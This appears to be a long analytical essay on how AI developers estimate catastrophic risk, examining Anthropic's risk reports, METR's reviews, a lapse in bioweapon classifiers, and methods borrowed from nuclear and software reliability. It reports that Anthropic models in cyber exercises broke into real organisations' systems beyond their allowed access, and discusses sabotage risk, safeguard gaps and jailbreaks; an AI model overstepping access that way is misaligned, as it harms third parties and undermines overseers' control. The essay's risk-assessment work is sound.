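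If the first claim is false, the rest of the argument could therefore fail with it. Suppose the first reading in the table is right if the claim is true, and the second is right if it is false. With a 5% chance that the claim is false, the total risk is about 0.085%, 17 times the first reading's figure. The possibility that the claim is false accounts for 94% of that risk, so better evidence on the other claims would hardly change the estimate.

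Two more claims deal with risks outside the formula. The first is that the list of eight pathways is good enough. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a developer that prepares for eight listed dangers learns little about how it would cope with a ninth. The second is that the risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose is "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk then can't be "very low", because it includes this one.

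### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic gives a different reason for the higher rating. The Next Web reports that the company cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber security tests, and that it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in its own tests, in which Claude was supposed to attack simulated computers in exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a fourth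 that the search had missed. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The incidents are weak evidence that Claude has dangerous aims, because a model that believes it is in an exercise may attack a real computer by mistake. They are stronger evidence that Anthropic didn't know everything its models had been doing. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February edition. So when Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", it didn't know that an early version had already broken into somebody's systems.

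A developer can reasonably raise a rating while keeping the argument for the old one. In the example above, if the incidents raise the chance that the first claim is false from 5% to 10%, the total risk nearly doubles, even though the argument is unchanged. But the risk then has to include the chance that the argument is wrong, and an argument that supports "very low" only if it contains no serious mistake does not support an overall rating of "very low". Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with Anthropic that its argument supported that overall rating, and is inclined to call the risk "medium".

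People inside Anthropic disagreed too. The company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft of the misalignment section. According to the model's review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Neither word was defined, so two colleagues could disagree about the rating despite estimating the same probability, or agree on it with estimates that differed by a factor of 100.

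The model's review described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but said it had not had time to address them in more detail. The review acknowledged that a Claude model is an odd judge of a report on the trustworthiness of Claude models. Its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, just as a manager's "weak" rating deserves more weight than a "strong" one, because the model and the manager may both be biased toward favorable ratings.

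### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic changed its misalignment ratings because it became less confident, and its weapons rating because it discovered that one of its safeguards had not been working as assumed.

In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers that block conversations about making biological weapons. Its case for the February rating rested on these classifiers and several other measures, including bug bounties to test them, searches for publicly available universal jailbreaks, vetting of customers exempt from them, and protection of the model's weights. Nearly all of this concerns how well the classifiers work and who can get around them.

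But the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web, citing the August edition, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 and produced about 133 million exchanges with the models. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating fixed answers. Outside companies had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

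The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic reached its usual human and automated reviewers. The February edition came out while the gap was still open, and Anthropic now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The mistake was therefore about which use the classifiers covered, and testing the classifiers themselves would not have revealed it. Anthropic had allowed for public universal jailbreaks on at most one day in five, but the classifiers were absent for these contractors every day for 11 months. In the hospital example, a similar gap affecting only 1% of use made the residual risk 11 times as high.

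### What the retrospective review found

After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written in that period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the red-teaming group.

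They found a few conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was "very unlikely" to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good news, and much better evidence than an assurance that nothing seems to have gone wrong. Going back through 133 million exchanges also took more effort than most organisations put into checking an old rating, but the review has limits.

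The red-teaming transcripts are the hardest to judge because someone who wants help with a weapon and a red-teamer whose job is to ask for it may type the same words. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors before April 2026. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from people with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. Staff might also have read such a transcript without recognising it, and they did not read any harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 may have failed to flag.

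We would expect a clean result even if the risk had been fairly high. At the rate Righetti assumed for science and engineering graduates with AI, the chance that any of 50,000 contractors would try to cause an epidemic is about 1 in 300 a year, assuming no attackers took the job for that purpose. The review is therefore evidence that the gap did no harm, but we can't tell from it whether "very low" or "low" was the right rating for February.

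According to The Next Web, Anthropic revised its rating of the risk in February to "low" because the discovery made it think it was more likely to have other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about. This reasoning seems right, since finding one forgotten group of users is a reason to think there may be others, even if the first group did no damage. UBS reached a similar conclusion about its controls in 2011, after losing $2.3 billion.

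A second failure on the same platforms supports this view. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's weights or any customer data.

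The correction shows that a verbal rating can be wrong, at least when it depends on a checkable fact, but it can't show how wrong the rating was. If Anthropic had put the February risk at, say, 1 in 10,000 a year, it would have had to say whether the gap raised it to 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 1,000.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of all three of Anthropic's reports. It has usually agreed with the ratings but has been much more critical of the arguments for them.

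Its sharpest criticism concerns the February rating of "very low" for automated research and development, the risk that AI advances science and technology faster than society can cope with. Anthropic had based the rating partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had considered only full automation of research, although AI could speed up research substantially long before that.

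METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. So the rating was probably correct, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. This matters because a company has to decide whether to release a model before such later evidence exists.

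How much METR could see varied a lot between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both complete and redacted drafts. For the March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (METR, 2026), it provided the unredacted report and, three weeks later, a revised version. For an update to the May review, METR (2026) could use five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

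The review of August's misalignment argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the outcome as doubts about the method but agreement that the risk is low.

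METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

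That threshold is reached when AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to contribute. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Part of its evidence was a test based on research problems its staff had already solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would do so for about 85%.

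METR and Anthropic can agree about the risk and still disagree about the threshold, because an early-warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. Anthropic's main fear is that AI research will keep accelerating itself until it produces the equivalent of a thousandfold scale-up or more within a year, and a doubling falls far short of that. But a doubling is hard to measure. If progress that used to take 12 months now takes six and a half, the pace has risen by a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. At five and a half months the factor is 2.2, which is above it, and nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to be sure which is true.

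The threshold has practical consequences that the word "low" does not, because Anthropic has listed safety measures that it plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. These include ambitious security projects and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than its bug bounties do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had made only marginal progress on these measures by August. If METR's suspicion is right, they were already due.

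Readers can't judge the dispute over the threshold for themselves, because little of the evidence behind either view is public. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

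METR's agreement lends the ratings some support, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and could presumably have rejected a rating too. But it isn't a fully independent check. METR depended on Anthropic for most of the inside information, and it is easy to agree that a risk is "low" when neither side has to define the word. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also demand an outside review of a risk report, but it had not demanded one for the August edition by the time that edition came out.

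### What Google and OpenAI publish

Google and OpenAI organise their main safety documents around individual models. Google reports whether a model has reached the company's capability thresholds and whether it finds the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's system cards contain far more test results, such as the refusal rates for Astra. These results are easier to check than a verbal rating, but readers have to work out how much risk remains. Anthropic also publishes system cards, but its risk reports cover all the company's models together, including those it uses only internally, and revisit earlier ratings.

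Anthropic said it disclosed the inactive classifiers partly so that other developers would look for similar gaps. When The Next Web covered the disclosure in August, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors may have had no such gap, not looked for one, or found one and not disclosed it. An uncorrected rating therefore does not show that a company is safer, and treating it as if it did would penalize the developer that checked.

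Using the same assessor for every company makes comparison easier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR examined all four over the same four weeks and reports that, with a few stated exceptions, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

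## What evidence could test a very small risk estimate?

People can test the claims about controls that an estimate like "below 1 in 10,000 a year" relies on, because controls fail often enough for people to count the failures. Testing the estimate itself by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens would take tens of thousands of years of comparable operation. Software engineers and the nuclear industry faced this problem decades before AI developers did.

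### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run *n* times without failing. If its true chance of failure each time is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

upper limit on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Any *p* above 3/*n* would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is called the upper 95% bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can rule out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a risk of 0.5%.

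Supporting "below 1 in 10,000 a year" therefore takes about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. Ten developers with five comparable models each would need 600 years. If one catastrophe happened, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 system-years.

Counting each conversation as a separate trial doesn't add evidence about the yearly risk. If a model handles a billion conversations in a year without a catastrophe, that only shows that the risk is below three in a billion per conversation. At three in a billion, the next billion conversations would bring three catastrophes on average. One year without a catastrophe rules out only a yearly chance of catastrophe above 95%.

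*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when an assessor combines several risks. If a developer lists 20 routes to disaster and none has occurred in *n* years, applying the rule to each route and adding the results gives 60/*n*. Applying it once, to a disaster by any of the 20 routes, gives 3/*n* from the same evidence.

### Software that must almost never fail

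Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for flight controls. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't help much. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

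Butler and Finelli describe an exception. If a system receives one input a month in use, but testers can try ten inputs a second, testing takes only 16 days. AI safeguards are partly similar, because real attempts at a catastrophe are rare and testers can produce attacks quickly. But the test inputs have to resemble those the system will meet in use, and attackers choose inputs that differ from the ones tested.

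Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what somebody with no other knowledge of a system should believe after watching it run. If the system has run for a time *t* without failing, this observer should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* without failing. The observer's estimate of the chance of a failure in the next year should fall to 1 in 10,000 only after 9,999 years without a failure. An observer who already had good reason to think the system safe could be more confident, but very little of that confidence would come from the record.

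A developer's success with earlier products is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fail a requirement that all ten earlier products met. Extremely reliable systems do exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers knew this only because many copies had been in use for a long time.

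All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, that the new fault can be worse by any amount, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to be sure. An AI developer that replaces its model every six months never collects more than six months of evidence about any one model, and its classifiers may change much more often. Some of the old evidence probably applies to the new version, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so nobody can say how much of it applies.

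Computers have since made much longer tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* but note that doubts about the test itself then become the main limit. An AI developer could have one model attack another a billion times. If there is a 1% chance that the program marking the results can't detect the most dangerous kind of failure, a billion clean results would not reduce that 1% chance.

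### How nuclear engineers build an estimate

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into events that happen often enough to measure. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain how their employer, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses the method. Analysts start from a disturbance, such as a power cut, and draw an event tree of the ways the plant's systems could respond. For each system, a fault tree shows which combinations of broken parts would stop it working. The analysts take the parts' failure rates from operating records where they can, multiply the likelihoods along each path and add up the results for thousands of paths.

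Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that both its backup generators then fail one time in 500, and that the crew then fails to cool the reactor by other means one time in 50. The yearly chance of core damage (severe damage to the fuel) by this path is 1/20 × 1/500 × 1/50, or 1 in 500,000. Analysts can check the inputs without waiting 500,000 years, because 100 such plants would lose outside power about five times a year. They can also allow for a single cause that disables both generators. If each generator fails one time in 50, both would fail together one time in 2,500 if their failures were independent. The 1 in 500 used here is five times as high, so it already allows for shared causes.

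Near misses provide more evidence. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff review every event report that American nuclear plants must file, and calculate how close the more serious events came to core damage. An event that raised the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million is a "precursor", and one that raised it by at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor. One precursor the NRC listed for 2024 was an oil leak from a failed gasket, which affected a backup generator at the FitzPatrick plant for 195 days.

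At the invented plant, losing one generator would raise the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50,000. Over 195 days, that adds just under 1 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage. Even if the plant ran normally throughout, the analysts learn something about how often generators break and how long the fault lasts. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) collected such precursors in what they call by far the largest open database, and combined them with generic plant models to estimate the industry's risk.

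### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

Critics distrust the totals these methods produce. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recalls that in 1966 General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. It assumed that three subsystems would each fail only once in 100 years and multiplied the three chances, as with the three safeguards in the hospital example. In 1978, the NRC announced that it did not consider the overall risk figures in its own first major study, published in 1975, to be reliable.

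Raju compares more recent estimates with the accident record. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and fuel had melted in eight reactors, or about one meltdown per 1,900 reactor-years. The makers of three newer designs had estimated between one and seven core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years. Even at the highest of these rates, we would expect only 0.01 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years.

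Three of the eight accidents were at Fukushima in 2011, where the tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Siu and colleagues reply that such statistics treat all reactors as "exchangeable", ignoring differences in design, site and operators, as well as improvements over time. None of the accidents happened at the newer designs whose risk estimates Raju criticises. Raju still finds a conflict after allowing for large safety improvements over time, but only by assuming how fast safety improved. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* gives the defenders some support, since it finds that accidents became much less frequent after Chernobyl in 1986, but it also finds that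 the rate has stayed roughly constant since.

The estimates for existing American plants fit the American record better. According to Siu and colleagues, these mostly come from the plants' operators and range from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. American reactors of the relevant type had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the median were right for every reactor, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be 17%. The record is therefore consistent with the estimates, but it doesn't confirm them, because Siu and colleagues calculate that it is also compatible with any rate from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000 a year.

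The defenders are right that a meltdown in 1986 is weak evidence about a reactor designed in 2006. But by the same argument, they can't use the accident-free years of old reactors as evidence for new ones. Their better argument is that the method is good at comparing options. Engineers can estimate how much a third generator would help by running the same model with and without it, so many of the errors cancel out. They can therefore know that the generator is worth buying without knowing whether the plant's total risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

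### What happens often enough to count

AI developers can copy the part of the nuclear method that works best, which is measuring frequent failures. The rule of three makes modest claims about controls cheap to check:

| Developer's claim | A test that would support it |
|---|---|
| Classifiers screen at least 99.9% of conversations | Pick 3,000 conversations at random and find all of them in the classifiers' records |
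| Classifiers miss less than 1% of known types of attack | Send 300 such attacks through the public product and see all of them blocked |
| Staff notice a dead classifier within a day | Switch one off on test accounts, without warning, and time the response |

The tester has to draw the sample from the computers that run the model. The setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers also switched off logging, so a tester who sampled the safety team's logs would have found nothing wrong.

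Similarly, a developer that estimates time to detection by averaging how long it took to find past faults leaves out the faults it hasn't found, which may have lasted longest. Planting faults avoids this problem because the tester knows when each one started.

A developer could also analyse near misses as the NRC does, by estimating how likely a catastrophe was given what had gone wrong. For Anthropic's gap, Righetti's figures imply a chance of about 1 in 300 a year that one of the 50,000 contractors would try to cause an epidemic. Multiplying this by the chances that the attacker could make the virus (11%) and that it would spread (20%) gives about a 1 in 17,000 chance of an epidemic over the 11 months, before allowing for police work or the weaker models of the time.

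The calculation looks like the one for the broken generator, but its inputs are much worse, because nobody can check how many contractors would try to start an epidemic the way engineers can check how often generators fail. The method would still be useful for ranking incidents, since a gap that exposed 500 similar people for the same length of time would be a hundredth as serious, whatever the true figure is.

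### A quarterly scorecard

Measuring these rates shows how the controls worked in the past. A residual risk estimate is about the future, so a better test is whether the developer can predict the rates. Suppose a developer forecasts four events before each quarter begins, and an overconfident colleague does the same. The figures are invented.

| Event in the coming quarter | Developer | Colleague | Did it happen? |
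|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers miss over 1% of planted attacks | 20% | 2% | No |
| A product goes unscreened for over an hour | 30% | 2% | Yes |
| Staff take over a day to notice a planted fault | 10% | 2% | No |
| Somebody publishes a universal jailbreak | 40% | 2% | Yes |

A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The developer scores 0.225 and the colleague 0.48. Forecasting 50% for every event would score 0.25, so the developer did only slightly better than somebody who knew nothing.

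Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, writing 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while writing 5% gives a worse one of 0.27. Under the AMA, by contrast, banks had an incentive to understate their risk.

With only four events, one quarter's results are mostly luck. If the developer forecasts ten events a quarter at 10% each, about four of the year's 40 events should happen if the forecasts are accurate, and about 12 if the true chance of each is 30%. An assessor who fails the developer when eight or more happen would wrongly fail an accurate developer about 4% of the time and wrongly pass the overconfident one about 6% of the time. A year is therefore enough to tell 10% from 30%, provided the events are independent. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000 equally well would take about 40,000 system-years.

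A developer could cheat by choosing easy questions or by not looking for failures. An outsider should therefore choose the questions, plant the faults and publish the forecasts before the quarter starts. Anthropic's 2025 prediction about public universal jailbreaks is close to such a forecast. Its upper limit of one day in five means at most 18 days with such a jailbreak in a 90-day quarter.

### Why good scores would not be enough

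Good scores would show that a developer knows the state of its own controls. In the hospital example, they would be a reason to believe that each safeguard misses about 10% of attempts. They would not support the 2% starting figure, which depends on attackers, or the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

Suppose the three safeguards fail independently in one version of the example, and in another there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared flaw disables all three for the whole year. The residual risk is 0.002% in the first version and 0.022% in the second. But there is a 95% chance that the flaw will not appear in five years, and until it does, the same forecasts will score the same in both versions. Similarly, someone at Fukushima could have forecast every ordinary generator failure correctly without knowing about the tsunami.

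Bad scores would be more informative than good ones. If a developer gives each of its controls a 2% chance of failing within three months, and half of them fail, we have good reason to ignore its estimate that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000.

### Sharing incidents

A single developer may have a certain type of failure only once in five years. Ten developers that pooled their records would see two a year and could learn from each other's failures, as banks did with their pooled loss data. Pooling helps much less with the catastrophe itself. Ten developers with one comparable system each would still need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to support an annual risk limit of 1 in 10,000.

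Much of what outsiders know about near misses in AI comes from what developers choose to publish. This makes companies hard to compare, because a developer that searches harder finds more. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, for example, missed one of the four. A useful pool of near-miss reports would need common definitions, a record of how hard each company searched, and the amount of use behind each count, since ten incidents in a million conversations is a rate a thousand times higher than ten in a billion.

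Companies also have reasons not to contribute. An incident report may embarrass the company that files it, help a competitor or reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers. Nuclear operators have similar reasons, but US law requires American operators to report to the NRC.

### Auditors with deep access

Auditors could check the facts behind a rating without making them public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An auditor who traced every way people access a model might well have found Anthropic's contractor platforms.

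The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe the first as the peak of current practice, though auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much auditors' access can vary. The second level, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more inside information and less trust in the company's statements. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in the idea, but they are frank about how much work remains.

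Brundage and colleagues expect that some conclusions of even a good audit could become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to expire when its assumptions stop being true. They also want rules to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and a body to audit the auditors. A case from finance suggests that their concern about auditors is justified. UBS's auditor approved controls that the bank later admitted had been ineffective.

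The rule of three limits auditors too. They can establish whether a classifier is running, how a company chose its figures and whether it hid an incident, but no amount of access will show them the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has the opposite incentive to a developer that wants a low rating. It can also make cover conditional on an audit, and it sees claims from many customers. But Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, governments had yet to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They recommend that governments decide quickly and require frontier AI companies to have explicit cover for these risks to win public contracts.

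An insurance premium gives limited information about catastrophic risk. If a policy pays at most £1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is £1 billion or £1 trillion, so the price can't reflect the difference. The insurer also has no past claims to work from. It may use the developer's estimate, or add a large margin because it doesn't trust any available estimate.

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to price a very small risk. Suppose a large release of radioactive material would cost £100 billion. The expected loss is then about £7,700 a year at the rate the French company Areva estimated for its reactor, but about £33 million a year at the rate Raju calculates from past accidents. Raju argues that the industry's position in debates over liability shows that it doesn't trust its own low figures. That may be so, but a company could believe the £7,700 figure and still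 refuse a liability that would bankrupt it.

Insurance is a better source of evidence on smaller harms, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes a customer's files. Claims for these harms could build up within a year or two, and an insurer that had to pay them would want to see the developer's quarterly forecasts before setting a price.

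## Should decisions rest on risk estimates or on fixed requirements?

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can test the risk estimate. Suppose a developer estimates that its new model, with all safeguards running, has between a 0.001% and a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The top of this range is 1,000 times the bottom, which is wide but plausible, since Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons spanned a factor of 400. Experts disagree about how much weight to give such an estimate. The best approach is probably to set minimum requirements that no estimate can lower, and to use estimates only to decide what to add.

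### A limit on the risk itself

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for SaferAI, which built the cyber attack models, argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that decisions should rest on a numerical limit. The developer would first set a "risk tolerance", a level of risk it must not exceed, preferably stated as the probability of a given amount of damage per year. Where damage is hard to quantify, the limit could be the probability of a described event. They give the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

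Other industries have such limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In the British nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

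The best argument for a stated risk limit is that developers accept some risk with every release. Without a stated limit, a developer still chooses how much risk to accept, but outsiders can't see how much. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit through a democratic process, because the public bears the risk.

A limit also determines how good the safeguards have to be. In the hospital example, the risk without safeguards was 2% a year. If the limit is 0.1%, the safeguards may let through at most 5% of that risk. If they let through more, Campos and colleagues propose halting development until the safeguards improve.

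But estimates of risk without safeguards are often uncertain by a factor of 100. If the 2% could be anything from 0.2% to 20%, the share of the risk that safeguards could be allowed to miss would range from 50% to 0.5%. A 50% failure rate is easy to achieve, but GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was as low as 0.5% on only one of OpenAI's four refusal tests.

A rule also has to specify which figure in the range counts. With a limit of 0.1%, the answer for the model with the wide range depends entirely on this choice:

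| Figure compared with the limit | Yearly risk | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.001% | Yes |
| Middle, in terms of ratios | 0.03% | Yes |
| Average, if each tenfold band is equally likely | 0.14% | No |
| Top of the range | 1% | No |

The average is the right figure for a decision, because it is the overall chance of a catastrophe given everything the assessor believes. But nine-tenths of it comes from the highest band, 0.1% to 1%, where there is probably the least evidence. If the developer argues that the top of the range should be 0.5%, the average falls to 0.08% and the model passes. German banks reported default risks 22% to 29% lower when a low figure reduced the capital they had to hold, so we should expect developers to find such arguments.

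Testing doesn't solve this problem in aviation either. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could run flight software for long enough to confirm that it meets such a limit. Regulators therefore can't rely on the limit alone and also have to look at how engineers designed and checked the software.

### Capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) agrees that a limit on risk is the more principled approach, but says risk estimates are too unreliable to determine release decisions directly. It recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

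This moves the argument about the estimate earlier, before a finished product is waiting for approval. It also gives testers something to observe. Suppose the threshold is the ability to help an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus. If the model in the example has that ability, the developer must apply the safeguards it listed in advance, whether the remaining risk is 0.001% or 1%.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) take a position between this and a numerical limit. They would sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and set safeguards for each tier. They would use numbers for cyber attacks, because incident reports already exist and small attacks will probably come before large ones. Where the error bars are too large, they would use descriptions of harmful scenarios, or capabilities alone if scenarios didn't work either.

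They have good reasons to put capabilities last. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, and a model with uneven abilities might fail the tested task but manage a different dangerous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that capability thresholds often leave out factors outside the model, such as who might attack and how. The version of Gemini 4 Argon for vetted defenders had the same abilities as the public version but very different users.

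A more basic difficulty is that fixed requirements still depend on an uncertain estimate. Somebody has to judge that the listed safeguards are enough for a model with a certain ability, and that judgement may be wrong by the same factor of 100. Fewer people will notice the judgement once it is part of a threshold. Companies can also move their thresholds, as Anthropic did for novel weapons, and they differ on whether reaching one is a reason to stop or to add safeguards.

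### A safety case with a named owner

A third group would base the decision on a structured argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on the safety-case tradition, which began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers first try to remove each hazard, then reduce the risk from those they can't remove, and record what they did about the remaining risk. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

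Feakins and colleagues criticise most AI safety cases for starting too late, when the model is ready to deploy. Aircraft safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout the design as well as on flight tests. By the same reasoning, a developer should have to justify both its choice of training data and its test results. A safety case can include this kind of evidence, which a single probability would not show. Naming an owner also helps prevent confusion over responsibilities like that at UBS.

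British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost £100 billion and that a further safeguard would halve the risk for £20 million a year. The safeguard would prevent £0.5 million of expected damage a year at the bottom of the example's range and £500 million at the top. If "grossly disproportionate" means a cost of ten times the benefit, the owner can refuse the safeguard only if the risk is below 0.004%. The owner could hardly claim to know that when the range goes up to 1%.

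ALARP therefore makes good use of a poor estimate, because whoever wants to do less has to show that the risk is small. It works less well for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Although they suggest that ALARP eases this problem, it doesn't seem to, because no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm. Taken literally, ALARP would then require every possible safeguard, including never building the model.

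The main danger of safety cases is what engineers call "paper safety", where people write the document to approve a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues think that proper risk management throughout development prevents this. But a risk owner at an AI company works for the organisation that wants to release the model, while most of the people at risk have no say. Given a risk estimate of 0.001% to 1%, one owner could accept the risk and another could refuse it, each with a respectable justification.

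### The same requirements for everyone

The last option is to ignore developers' estimates. The Basel Committee replaced banks' operational-risk models with a formula based on size and past losses. Similarly, a regulator could set fixed requirements for every large AI developer, such as screening 99.9% of conversations, noticing planted faults within a day and letting outsiders test a version of the model without safeguards.

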